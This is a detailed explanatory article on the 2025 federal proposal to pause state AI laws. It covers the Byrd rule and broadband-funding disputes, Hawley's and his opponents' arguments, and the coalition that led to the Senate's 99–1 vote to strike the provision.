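# Josh Hawley and the Defeat of the Federal Moratorium on State AI Laws

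## What the moratorium would have done

On July 1, 2025, the U.S. Senate voted 99–1 to strike a provision from a large budget bill. The provision was meant to stop states from enforcing their own laws on artificial intelligence. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, was among the first in his party to oppose it. The Senate passed the rest of the bill later that day, according to *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025), an analysis by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank.

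The provision, which became known as the moratorium, was a response to a surge in state AI legislation. By June 2025, state lawmakers had filed more than 1,000 AI bills that year, and 28 states had adopted at least 75 measures, according to figures Tuquero (2025) gathered for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Supporters of the moratorium called this a patchwork, and Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, said it would drive AI development abroad and make the country lose its race with China.

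Federal law preempts state law when it overrides it. Congress can replace the preempted laws with federal rules, but the moratorium would have preempted state AI laws without replacing them. In *The House Reconciliation Bill's AI Preemption Clearly Violates the Byrd Rule*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2025) called such broad preemption without replacement unprecedented. The closest examples he named were much narrower. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 kept states from regulating airline rates, routes and services, and the Internet Tax Freedom Act kept them from taxing internet access.

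### The House text

The House of Representatives passed its version of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's package of tax and spending changes, by 215 votes to 214 on May 22, 2025, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Section 43201 would have given the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize its computer systems with commercial AI, and the moratorium came directly after that provision. It would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any of their own laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems" in interstate commerce. AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, contains the full wording.

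The term "automated decision system" covered far more than chatbots. It meant any process built on machine learning, statistical modeling or data analytics whose score, classification or recommendation materially influences or replaces a human decision. The Senate drafts kept the definition. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, warned in her memo *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that it could block state oversight of insurance algorithms, autonomous vehicles and the models used to set utility rates.

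The moratorium would have blocked enforcement of state AI laws until 2035, though existing statutes would have stayed on the books and legislatures could have kept passing new ones. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, concluded in *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back* that the ban would almost certainly have covered Colorado's 2024 AI law, because it imposes duties on the companies that develop and deploy AI. The ban would also almost certainly have covered laws requiring chatbot operators to disclose that customers are talking to a machine, and laws giving people a human review of adverse automated decisions. MultiState thought it would probably also have covered laws requiring disclaimers on political deepfakes and laws prohibiting unauthorized digital replicas of real people. States could have kept their rules for their own agencies'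 use of AI.

States could still have enforced any provision that carried a criminal penalty. The House added this exemption late, and a committee spokesperson told IAPP that the changes mattered for enforcing laws on child sexual abuse material. States could also have enforced laws that removed obstacles to AI, for instance by speeding up permits.

There was disagreement over whether the moratorium would have spared general laws, such as a statute against consumer fraud. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who defended the moratorium in the House, said states could still use consumer protection laws that did not single out AI. Weil replied that the text did not say this, and the wording supports him. Unless the criminal exemption applied, a law had to pass all three of the moratorium's tests, which were joined by the word "and". Its primary purpose and effect had to be to help AI spread.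 It could place no substantive requirement on AI beyond those in federal law or in general laws that treated comparable non-AI systems the same way. Any fee had to be reasonable and based on cost. A fraud statute easily passes the second test but fails the first, because no legislature wrote it to promote AI. Obernolte's reading could still hold only if a court found that a general fraud statute does not "regulate" AI in the first place.

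### The Byrd rule

Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to get past a filibuster. A reconciliation bill, a special kind of budget bill, needs only a simple majority, which the Republicans had with 53 seats. But the Byrd rule keeps non-budgetary provisions out of such bills. The Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025) explains that a provision is out of order if it changes neither federal spending nor revenue, or if its budgetary effect is "merely incidental" to some other purpose. Any senator can object to such a provision, and waiving the objection takes 60 votes. In practice, the Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan adviser on the rules, hears both parties before the debate, and the majority usually drops what she advises against.

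Weil thought the House text had almost no chance with the Senate parliamentarian. In 2021 she had advised against including a higher federal minimum wage in a reconciliation bill, although the official estimate showed substantial budgetary effects. A ban on state AI laws had a far weaker link to federal money. The Byrd rule does allow a provision with no budgetary effect of its own if it is a term or condition of spending that has one. According to the Congressional Research Service, the usual test is whether removing the condition would change the spending estimate. Supporters of the House text argued that state regulation would interfere with the $500 million program. Weil found it hard to believe that the Commerce Department could not update its own computers unless fifty states stopped enforcing their AI laws for a decade.

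### Cruz's rewrite

Cruz's committee released a different text on June 5. Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition* reported that an aide said the Byrd rule had prompted the change. The new text would have put the $500 million into the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program, or BEAD, a fund of about $42 billion that Congress created in 2021 to extend high-speed internet. States could have spent the new money on AI infrastructure, but only if they paused their AI regulations.

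The policy was much the same, but its legal form was new, which matters a great deal under the Byrd rule. Reconciliation generally cannot impose a regulatory command, but Congress may attach conditions to federal money, and these usually survive. R Street Institute's *Limits of Budget Reconciliation Under the Byrd Rule's "Merely Incidental" Test* gives a precedent from the other party. In 2022, Democrats tied energy tax credits to the payment of prevailing wages, and the requirement withstood a challenge.

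Elizabeth MacDonough, the Senate parliamentarian, cleared Cruz's provision over the weekend of June 21. The law firm Covington called the ruling a surprise in *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025), a post on its blog Inside Global Tech. The ruling meant that the moratorium could pass with a simple majority, and that opponents could no longer count on the rules to remove it and might have to win a vote. They could try during the vote-a-rama, the long run of amendment votes before the Senate's final vote on a reconciliation bill, when a simple majority could strike the provision. Hawley, who opposed the moratorium because he wanted to regulate AI, had been planning such an amendment with Democrats since early June.

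### $500 million or $42 billion

Cruz published the revised text on June 25. It called the moratorium a "temporary pause", though it would still have lasted ten years. The Senate Commerce Committee's one-page summary, *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race*, said the conditions would bind a state "if - and only if" it chose to take a share of the new $500 million, so a state that declined the money could regulate as it liked.

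Cantwell answered that the text put all $42.45 billion at risk. This mattered a great deal because a state that wanted to keep its AI laws might well have turned down the new money, which came to 1.2% of the program, but few states could have given up their whole broadband grant.

Her case rested on the wording of subsection (p) of the June 25 text, under which "no amounts made available to carry out this section" could go to a state that did not comply with the pause. "This section" is the statute that set up the entire BEAD program. Cruz's side gave a reply that seemed good on its face. The condition applied only to money that the government obligated, meaning legally committed, after the bill became law, and it had already obligated all the old money. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding* (2025) reported that, according to Cruz's office,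 the Congressional Budget Office had confirmed this reading.

But subsection (p) also covered money obligated for spending by "any other subgrantee", which in this program means the companies that build the networks. No state had reached that stage. Cantwell's memo traced the consequences for Utah, which had a BEAD allocation of $317 million and a law requiring businesses to disclose when customers are dealing with generative AI:

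1. Utah would have to certify that it was complying with the pause, even if it wanted none of the new money.
2. Until it certified, it could not pass any of the $317 million on to broadband companies.
3. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, could withdraw the grant for noncompliance.
4. The agency could then offer the money back with the AI condition attached, or give it to states that had accepted the pause.

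Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did not help Cruz's case when he wrote, on the day Cruz published the text, that the bill would create a single national standard and end "the chaos of 50 different state laws". The Center for American Progress pointed out that a voluntary program could hardly do that unless every state joined.

Cantwell had the stronger argument about the June 25 wording. If Cruz meant to cover only the new $500 million, he only needed to cross-reference the paragraph that appropriated it, as Tech Policy Press' *Senate May Force States to Choose Between AI Oversight and Universal Broadband* notes. MacDonough seems to have had doubts too. She reopened her review, and by June 26 senators were saying she wanted a rewrite. A source told reporters that the problem was uncertainty over which funds the condition covered, according to Axios' *Senators say parliamentarian has reopened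 AI pause review* (2025).

The last draft of the provision, the U.S. Senate's *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*, added the missing cross-reference. Its subsection (p) covers only "funds made available under subsection (b)(5)(A)", which is the new $500 million. The Center for American Progress acknowledged that the June 27 rewrite addressed nearly every problem it had raised about the older money. MacDonough cleared the provision again the same day.

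Under the last draft, if a state took any of the new money and then broke the pause, NTIA could withdraw "grant funds awarded" to it. Nothing in the clause limited this to the new money, so a state that accepted a small AI grant could have put its whole broadband allocation at risk. Cruz's office did not really deny this. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025) reports its position that a state could lose older funds only if it took the extra money. Cantwell still objected that Lutnick, who had to approve each state's broadband plan, could refuse to do so until the state accepted the new money. Cruz's office said that she was "still wrong". The drafting alone could not settle this dispute, and the outcome would have depended on how the Commerce Department used its discretion.

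### One state law under both texts

Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 protects performers against unauthorized imitation of their voices, including by AI. A country singer could sue under the act if a company sold a program that cloned the singer's voice. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had the law in mind when she said in May that the country could not have a moratorium before Congress passed its own protections.

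Under the House text, the company could have argued that federal law barred Tennessee from enforcing the act against an AI system before 2035. The singer might have replied that a private lawsuit is not enforcement by the state. That reply would have been risky, because the exemptions list "civil liability" among the burdens that a state may not place on AI. The general-law exemption would not have helped the singer either, since the act exists to protect performers and does nothing to help AI spread. Tennessee could still have enforced any part of the act that carried a criminal penalty, but the singer's claim for damages would probably have failed, and the state could have done nothing to prevent that.

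Under Cruz's reading of the Senate text, Tennessee could have kept applying the act in full by turning down its share of the $500 million. Under Cantwell's reading of the June 25 wording, turning down the money could have frozen the state's broadband grant until it certified that it had stopped enforcing its AI laws.

If Tennessee had taken the money, the outcome would have depended on the exemptions. The last draft, which Cruz negotiated with Blackburn, changed them considerably and cut the pause to five years. Under the House text, a law had to meet all three tests. The new draft put an "or" between laws that promote AI and generally applicable laws, so a general law no longer had to promote AI to survive. Its examples of general laws included those protecting a person's "name, image, voice, or likeness", which closely describes the ELVIS Act. The draft also dropped the House's separate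 exemption for criminal penalties, and even a law among these examples had to operate "without undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The company selling the voice program would have argued that damages for every cloned song were such a burden, and a court would have had to decide without a definition of the phrase in the text.

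## Hawley's arguments and his opponents' replies

### Hawley's case

Hawley came out against the moratorium in late May 2025, just after the House passed it. In NOTUS's *Hawley Says He’ll ‘Do Everything I Can to Kill’ the AI Provision*, he called it "really terrible policy" and said he had thought Republicans were "the party of individual rights". He argued that people have a right to protect their personally identifiable information, and that artists have a right to protect their art, songs and writing. The moratorium would have kept states from defending these rights. He saw the arrival of AI as a reason to give people more rights.

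The same month he argued from federalism. He told Business Insider that states should be able to "try out different regimes" and see what suits them, according to the Washington Examiner's *Ban on AI regulations tucked into ‘big, beautiful bill’ could be deleted*. He added that AI needed "some sensible oversight" to protect people's liberties.

On June 12, Hawley called the measure "bad" and "extremely broadly written" (Whitford and Hughes, 2025, *US senators criticize state AI law moratorium as negotiations continue*). His objection to the drafting had some merit, given how much the term "automated decision system" covered.

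Hawley's distrust of large technology companies long predates the moratorium. His 2021 book *The Tyranny of Big Tech* called them the gravest threat to American liberty since the monopolies of the Gilded Age in the late nineteenth century. On September 4, 2025, two months after the Senate vote, he spoke at the National Conservatism Conference, a gathering of the nationalist right. In his prepared remarks, he said that for twenty years every so-called innovation from the technology industry had moved power "from us to them". He said phones had addicted children, and social media platforms had recorded every click and sold people's attention. He expected AI to entrench the same companies and put millions of people out of work, starting with drivers. He described the moratorium as an attempt by conservatives to destroy federalism "in the name of Big Tech".

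Much of the speech was about transhumanism, the idea that technology should carry people beyond the limits of the human body. Hawley said this ideology was driving the AI race and that it held the common man in contempt. A writer in The American Conservative replied that transhumanism was a fringe notion and a silly choice for conservatism's main enemy. However, Hawley's objections to the moratorium do not depend on his claims about transhumanism, and someone who thinks AI executives only want to make money could accept all of them.

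Hawley's case is populist because it sets ordinary people against a small and wealthy elite. In a January 2026 interview, Axios' *Inside Josh Hawley's anti-AI strategy*, he said Republicans should be the party "standing on the side of working people" and of the vulnerable, by which he meant children. He had no doubt AI companies would "get filthy rich", but asked whether AI would be good for children, parents and workers. He said talking to parents whose children had been harmed after using chatbots, and seeing the evidence of the chats, had convinced him that Congress had to act. He also warned that data centers could raise electricity bills for people who already found them too high. Axios described him as a potential 2028 presidential contender who was betting that these issues could turn his party against Big Tech.

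### The supporters' case

Obernolte, the moratorium's main defender in the House, gave the clearest account of the patchwork problem. He asked a House committee to imagine a federal agency navigating a "labyrinth" of fifty different sets of AI rules, and said that private companies already had to do this. He told TIME that small companies would suffer most, because large ones already have the lawyers and compliance staff to handle the paperwork. This is a good reply to Hawley in particular because, if Obernolte is right, state regulation strengthens the companies that Hawley wants to weaken.

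For example, according to Fortune (2026), a company selling a hiring program across the country has to keep records for four years and test for bias in California, meet separate impact-assessment rules in Colorado, and get an independent bias audit in New York City. The three places also define the key terms differently, so the company has to analyze the same product three times.

Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, told NOTUS that AI was "interstate commerce", which the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, later explained the argument in a post that MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy site, reproduced. He wrote that a company may develop a model in one state, train it in another, run it in a third and deliver it over a national network. MeriTalk reported that Cruz also relied on the Commerce Clause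 in September 2025, when he told a technology conference that contradictory state standards would ensure failure.

Supporters used the same reasoning to answer the federalism argument. Companies find it hard to build a separate product for each state, so the strictest state may in effect set the rules for everyone. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner argued that California and New York should not be able to "export" their rules to the rest of the country. This is a serious objection to the idea of states as separate laboratories, since a state's experiment can affect people who had no vote on it. But the Commerce Clause establishes only that Congress may override state AI laws, not whether it should or what should replace them.

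Supporters also thought the patchwork of state laws would help China. Rounds said it would slow American development and give adversaries "a leg up". Thom Tillis, a Republican senator from North Carolina, pointed out in The Dispatch's *GOP Lawmakers Wage Tug-of-War Over AI Regulation* that China does not regulate AI province by province. Cruz argued that light regulation of earlier technologies had brought innovation and jobs. Sacks also backed the pause as a way to hold back "AI Doomerism", which he saw as a growing force on the left, according to Axios (2025).

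Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) reported that the moratorium was the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta. It also had backing well beyond the largest firms. The Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI*, a collection of endorsements, includes statements from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the National Association of Manufacturers, the National Retail Federation and the American Innovators Network, which represents startups.

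Perhaps the most striking supporter of the moratorium was Jared Polis, the Democratic governor of Colorado, who had signed his state's broad AI law in 2024. His office said that a state-by-state patchwork "would leave consumers worse off overall", and he wanted to suspend state AI laws for several years while Congress wrote a national policy. *Two Cheers for the AI Moratorium!* (2025), an article from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, emphasized his support. Polis had direct experience with a state AI law, and opponents could not easily dismiss his position as a Republican favor to Big Tech.

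### Whether federal rules must come first

Most people on both sides said they wanted national rules eventually, but they disagreed about what should happen in the meantime. Hawley argued that Congress should not "kneecap our state governments" before it had acted itself. Members of Congress introduced more than 150 bills on AI between January 2023 and January 2025 and passed none, according to a study of Colorado's law by the Common Sense Institute (2025), a free-market think tank.

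One reply was that Congress had successfully preempted state laws before. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, cite the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which barred state laws that kept companies from offering telecommunications services, and the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998. They write that in both cases Congress left the field mostly free and relied on existing law to deal with any harm. Two differences weaken the comparison. AI companies had no equivalent of the Federal Communications Commission, which already regulated telecommunications companies. The moratorium also covered almost every kind of rule that a state might write for AI companies, whereas the 1998 act dealt only with taxes.

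The AEI article replied that state laws let members of Congress avoid difficult decisions, because they can point to the states and say that the system is working. It argued that a moratorium would remove this excuse and put pressure on Congress to legislate. The article gave the moratorium only qualified support because ten years seemed too long, and it suggested five instead.

The moratorium could easily have weakened the incentive to pass federal rules. Above all, technology companies wanted Congress to protect them from state laws. With ten years of protection, they would have had little reason to support federal rules, and they could have lobbied to extend the moratorium when it expired. Without it, they have to offer something in return for protection. After the Senate vote, the White House came to accept the need for such an exchange. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology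 adviser, had supported the 2025 moratorium, but by March 2026 he was saying "we can't have preemption without other stuff attached to it", according to Nextgov's *White House official advocates for a ‘give and take’ on state AI* (2026).

Some Democrats were willing to make that trade. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, called the patchwork "not ideal" in December 2025 and said he was not against preemption, but that state law "can't simply be replaced with nothing", according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Rep. Calls for Guardrails as Preemption Fight Shapes AI Talks* (2025). Hawley's side had the stronger argument, because supporters defended the moratorium as a step toward federal rules but gave little reason to expect Congress to pass them.

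### Whether the moratorium reached ordinary consumer protection

Frazier and Thierer gave the fullest defense of the claim that general laws would survive the moratorium. They distinguished between a law that applies to everyone and an extra duty that applies only to AI. For example, a state could keep enforcing its privacy law against an AI company. But if the state amended that law to require impact assessments only from companies using AI, the moratorium could block the amendment. They advised states to write neutral laws. A state worried about discrimination by AI in lending could strengthen its rules for all automated lending decisions.

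This was a sensible principle, but the House text did not clearly contain it. Frazier and Thierer list the exemptions as though a law needed to meet only one of them, but the House had joined them with "and". They acknowledge that the text never defined "regulating" and suggest that courts might have read the word narrowly, because judges often presume that Congress does not mean to displace the states' traditional powers. They also note that lawyers dispute whether this presumption applies when a statute expressly preempts state law. Consumers would therefore have depended on judges to preserve a protection that Congress could have written into the text.

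Cruz's last draft largely fixed this, and his committee said it would not affect neutral laws on privacy and children's online safety. Cantwell still called it "a brand-new shield against litigation and state regulation", according to IAPP. Her worry had some basis, because the draft did not define its test of "undue or disproportionate burden".

In September, Hawley said the moratorium could have thrown out strong laws against pornography and laws on children's online safety. That was an accurate description of the risk under the House text, at least for laws that regulated algorithms and carried no criminal penalty. It was much less accurate for the last version the Senate considered.

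Both sides agreed that the moratorium targeted laws written specifically for AI. Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025) reported that the consumer group Public Citizen had counted at least 200 state laws that the moratorium would have blocked. Supporters thought that general laws against fraud, discrimination and defective products could provide most of the same protection. State attorneys general, who enforce those general laws, were not convinced, and a bipartisan group of 40 opposed the moratorium, according to The Dispatch. They had an interest in keeping their powers, but they were also well placed to know how much the general laws could cover.

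### What the patchwork costs

Supporters of the moratorium often measured the patchwork of state laws by counting bills, which greatly exaggerates it. State legislators had introduced about 1,370 AI bills in 2025 by July 10, but states had adopted only about 100 measures, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Little tech braces for impact of state AI law patchwork* (2025). Many of the bills extended existing laws on intimate images or child sexual abuse material to images made with AI.

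CIO Dive reported that 65% of small businesses in a Chamber of Commerce survey were concerned about the compliance and litigation costs of differing state laws on privacy, AI and technology, up 14 percentage points from 2024. This is evidence of what business owners expect, but the survey did not measure what they had spent.

A figure of 17% recurs in the debate over costs. The Fortune article gives it as an industry estimate of how much compliance adds to the cost of an AI system. The App Association (2025), a trade group, gives 17.22% and attributes it to a study funded by the European Union. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) traces a figure of "up to 17%" to a 2021 estimate of what the EU's AI Act would cost. The figure therefore does not measure the cost of American state laws. It is also a poor argument against a patchwork of them, since the AI Act is a single law for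 the whole EU and the estimate, if anything, suggests that a uniform standard can be expensive too.

The largest estimates come from economic models of Colorado's law. The Common Sense Institute assumed that the law would raise production costs by 1% in six industries, including finance, healthcare and insurance. Using REMI, a commercial model of the regional economy, it estimated that Colorado would have about 40,000 fewer jobs in 2030 and lose more than $4 billion in GDP. The institute chose 1% to show the effect of even a small burden, not because it had measured the increase, and it mostly left out any benefits to consumers.

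The institute's separate estimate for AI developers was even more sensitive to its assumptions. It drew on a study of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2018 privacy law, that found a 17% fall in venture capital deals. Assuming a fall of that size, the institute estimated only 328 fewer jobs in Colorado. When it instead used the study's finding that the average deal raised 39.6% less money, it estimated 764. It reached its headline figure of 30,359 by cutting the whole technology sector's contribution to the state's growth by roughly 40%, which a finding about venture capital does not justify.

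Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the Chamber of Commerce, extended this work to the whole country. They estimated that rules like Colorado's could lead to the loss of up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in GDP by 2030. The estimate again starts from the 1%, which they describe as a decline in productivity that the institute "projects". Their lower estimate, 92,000 jobs, assumes that small businesses' investment in AI slows by 0.17%. Both estimates assume that Colorado's requirements apply everywhere, which would be a heavy national standard rather than a patchwork.

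The 1% figure looks high in a rough comparison with the GDPR, which is a different kind of law but a demanding one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study by Demirer and colleagues, which found that the GDPR raised companies' total production costs by between 0.1% and 0.6%. The same review found good evidence that the costs fell on small firms while large ones benefited, which supports Obernolte's point.

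California's official estimates are at least based on particular tasks. According to Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, the state's economists expected a business to spend 120 hours on its first year of privacy risk assessments, at a cost of $6,768. Complying with rules on automated decisions would take another 240 to 360 hours of programming, or about $22,000 to $33,000. Rinehart suspected these figures were too low and asked three chatbots to estimate the work as if they were compliance officers. Claude's and Grok's estimates for the risk assessments ranged from 400 to 580 hours, while ChatGPT's range of 90 to 250 hours included the official figure. Rinehart calls all of these estimates "heroic", and they again cover only one state's rules.

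Measuring the harm from a patchwork would require comparing what companies spend under several differing laws with what they would spend under one law of similar strictness. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done this for American state AI laws. The closest is a Canadian paper, *SCITUS* (2026), which collected data from 15 organizations, ten of them public bodies, that each had to comply with AI rules in about four jurisdictions. Assessing a system took 12 to 16 weeks, and organizations without their own experts paid outside ones $45,000 to $75,000 per system. Between 60% and 70% of the content in the separate sets of documents overlapped, so much of the work was duplicated. The sample is tiny, and the paper promotes a unified framework as the solution, but this is the kind of waste that Obernolte described.

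How much of the compliance cost falls on startups depends on the law. Frazier and Thierer use New York's proposed RAISE Act as an example of costs that would add up for "smaller labs and startups". But Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode told TIME that the bill targeted only companies that spend $100 million on computing power. Laws like Colorado's are a better example because they also cover businesses that only use AI, although Colorado exempted firms with fewer than 50 employees from its risk assessments.

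The patchwork of state laws probably imposes real costs, but nobody has shown that they are large enough to justify a ten-year ban. The argument about China is even weaker, because it holds only if these costs slow down the leading American developers.

### Federalism and a national standard

Hawley is open to national rules. In March 2026 he welcomed a White House framework that asked Congress to pass a federal standard as well as override state laws. According to Nextgov, he called this "a very different thing" from just saying no to the states. He thought the framework could work if it protected children, kept data centers from raising electricity rates and let states enforce their own zoning laws. He also said state laws on children's safety should stay in place "no matter what". He therefore disagrees with the moratorium's supporters about whether Congress should pass federal rules before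 it blocks state laws, and about what those rules should contain.

This is hard to reconcile with the federalism argument he made in May 2025, that states should be free to try different rules and find out what works for them. Even a good federal law would end most of those experiments if it overrode state laws.

Hawley could reply that states should act only until Congress is ready, and he came close to saying this in his September speech when he defended their freedom to move "first". But in the same speech he said that "only humans should drive cars and trucks". A federal law to that effect would overrule every state that wanted to allow driverless taxis. His argument from individual rights fits his later position much better. If people's data, work and children need protection, no matter who provides it, then a strong federal law is enough, and state laws are valuable mainly because Congress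 has not passed one.

His opponents had a similar difficulty reconciling their position with their support for states' rights. Privacy Daily's *Cruz Says AI Moratorium Won’t Impact Tennessee Copyright Law* (2025) reported that Cynthia Lummis, a Republican senator from Wyoming, said she favored states' rights "almost 100% of the time", but not on this issue. Obernolte also said that he strongly supported states' rights, and that states could pass their own AI laws once Congress had settled the core ones. He and Hawley agreed more in principle than their fight suggested, but Obernolte was willing to block state AI laws before Congress had written any of its own.

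## How the Senate came to vote 99–1 against the moratorium

### Hawley's plan to force a vote

Blackburn and Hawley were the first senators to oppose the moratorium publicly. Both spoke out in the hours before the House passed the budget bill on May 22, according to IAPP's *Congressional pushback on proposed US state-level AI law moratorium increases*. Hawley told NOTUS that he would do everything he could to kill the provision, and that it would reach President Trump's desk only over his own "firm opposition".

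NOTUS found that most of Hawley's Republican colleagues were receptive to the moratorium's goals, and Cruz called it "sound policy". But almost every senator NOTUS asked doubted that it would survive the Byrd rule, and Cruz already had a separate bill in mind in case it did not. Opponents could therefore hope that the parliamentarian would remove the moratorium for them.

Hawley prepared in case she let the provision through. On June 6, the day after Cruz released his rewrite, a Hawley spokesperson confirmed to Roll Call that the senator was planning an amendment with Democrats. If the provision was still in the bill when it reached the floor, he would force a vote on removing it during the vote-a-rama. He said the provision "better be out" (Caldwell, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Hotly Debated on Hill*).

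The plan became much more important after MacDonough cleared Cruz's text on the weekend of June 21. Democrats and the independents who vote with them held 47 seats, so they needed four Republicans to strike the provision, as Axios' *Blackburn AI pause deal off* (2025) noted. Three would have produced a tie, and an amendment fails on a tie. The Senate Press Gallery (2025) recorded such a tie during the same vote-a-rama, when three Republicans joined the Democrats to cut money for the White House budget office and lost 50–50.

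On Monday, June 23, Hawley told NOTUS that he did not know whether enough Republicans would support his amendment. When reporters asked if he would still offer it, he said "all options are on the table". Cruz said he was confident the provision would stay in the bill.

The next day Hawley appeared on the podcast of Steve Bannon, a former Trump aide with a large populist following. He promised that if opponents could not strip the moratorium from this bill, they would introduce another to remove it, according to The Texas Tribune. The promise was weaker than it sounds, because a separate bill would have needed 60 votes and Trump could have vetoed it.

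On June 25, Blackburn, Hawley and Rand Paul of Kentucky wrote to John Thune, the Senate majority leader, asking him to drop the provision. PYMNTS named all three as signatories, but The Texas Tribune's sources called it Blackburn's letter and said Hawley had signed on. Ron Johnson of Wisconsin was also firmly opposed, which made four Republicans, enough to remove the provision if every Democrat voted against it. Other Republicans were undecided. Jim Banks of Indiana said he was "torn", and John Cornyn of Texas worried about the provision's effect on his state's new AI law. Markwayne Mullin of Oklahoma told NOTUS that he had not been paying attention to it.

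### The alliance and its reasons

Blackburn's opposition was conditional from the beginning, because she wanted federal protections for children and musicians to come first. On June 24 she told Axios (2025) that she was willing to work with Cruz so that states could keep protecting people until there was a national standard. Hawley never made a similar public offer.

Paul, who had joined the opposition by June 12, objected to federal overreach, according to the Verge report *Senate drops plan to ban state AI laws*. His position was closer to traditional states' rights conservatism than to Hawley's wish to regulate AI companies.

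Among Democrats, Cantwell led the fight over broadband money and consumer protection. On June 18 she and Blackburn held a joint briefing with the attorneys general of Washington and Tennessee, one from each party (Broadband Breakfast, *Bipartisan Senators Oppose 10-Year Ban on State AI Regulation*, 2025). Ed Markey of Massachusetts planned to object formally to the House text under the Byrd rule. He complained that Republicans would stop governors and legislators from regulating AI but had no plan to regulate it themselves.

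Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, called the moratorium a violation of states' rights. She had voted for the House bill and later said she would have opposed it if she had known the provision was there. Because the Senate was changing the bill, the House had to vote on it again, and Greene said she would vote no if the moratorium was still in it. The bill had passed the House by a single vote, so this was a serious threat. The House Freedom Caucus, a group of hardline conservatives, also asked the Senate to remove the moratorium.

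Bannon and Mike Davis, who founded the right-wing advocacy group Article III Project, told their audience that the moratorium would let technology companies censor conservatives. Davis was thinking of laws in states such as Florida and Texas. Cruz later argued almost the reverse, that without a moratorium left-wing groups would use the laws of Democratic states to "mandate woke AI". The two arguments could both be true, since they concern different states' laws.

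Seventeen Republican governors asked Thune and House Speaker Mike Johnson on June 27 to remove the provision. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas led the letter, and Missouri's governor signed it, according to Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill*. The Republican governors (2025) praised the rest of the bill but wrote that this "one small portion" threatened to undo the states' work against the misuse of AI. Their letter probably mattered more to Republican senators than anything Democrats said. The 17 states had 32 of the 53 Republicans in the Senate, including Thune and two supporters of the moratorium, Rounds and Lummis.

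Advocacy groups tried to persuade the same senators. The Alliance for Secure AI, a Texas nonprofit, prepared advertisements for Fox News streaming and Newsmax that reminded viewers of conservative politicians' past warnings about AI, including Cruz's. The American Innovators Network lobbied for the moratorium with emails, calls and texts.

### The Cruz–Blackburn compromise

Blackburn announced on Sunday, June 29, that she had reached a deal with Cruz. She said she was pleased that the deal would exempt state laws protecting "kids, creators, and other vulnerable individuals" (Axios, *Blackburn, Cruz reach AI pause deal*, 2025). She also dropped her plan to offer an amendment removing the provision.

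The Congressional Record (2025) contains the full text of the deal, which Cruz filed as amendment 2602. It would have replaced the ten-year provision with these terms:

- For five years, a state that took any of the new $500 million could not enforce its laws regulating AI.
- As under the House text, the state could still enforce laws that promoted AI, and any fee had to be reasonable and based on cost.
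- It could also enforce generally applicable laws. The examples were laws on unfair or deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, rights of publicity, and a person's name, image, voice or likeness, as well as the common law, which judges develop through their decisions.
- The state had to certify that its grant recipients bought AI infrastructure through contracts the Commerce Department had negotiated, or on terms at least as cost-effective.

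The dispute was about a qualification in the third of these terms. A general law could address AI only "without undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and only to "reasonably effectuate the broader underlying purposes" of the law.

Within hours, Arnold and Bullock (2025), two lawyers at the Institute for Law and AI, a research organization, argued in *The AI Moratorium* that this qualification would probably defeat the laws Blackburn wanted to save. Their main example was Tennessee's ELVIS Act. The act almost entirely targets AI systems and their output, so AI companies would bear almost all of its burden, which makes the burden disproportionate even if it is small.

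Arnold and Bullock thought the test probably applied to every item on the list, not just the last one, the common law, as Blackburn might have hoped. A comma separates the test from the whole list, which suggests that it covers every item. Applying it only to the common law would also make little sense, because the common law is general and rarely singles out AI, whereas a statute like the ELVIS Act easily can. Arnold and Bullock expected companies to sue over the question in any case.

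The word "or" made the test even harder to pass. A state might persuade a court that a burden on AI companies was justified, and therefore not "undue", but still lose because the burden was disproportionate.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, defended the deal in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*. It described general laws as a broad category that includes civil rights law, product recalls and common-law remedies, and said that the compromise only named a few more examples. This reading is reasonable for an old fraud statute that also applies to an AI company, but it does little for laws that states passed because of AI, which were the ones Blackburn had negotiated to protect.

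On June 30, a coalition of over 130 organizations (2025) made the same objection in a letter to the Senate's leaders. The coalition argued that many children's safety laws burden AI systems "by design" because they were written to deal with algorithms. The signatories included Common Sense Media, the NAACP and Greenpeace USA, but also conservative groups such as the Institute for Family Studies and the Center for Arizona Policy.

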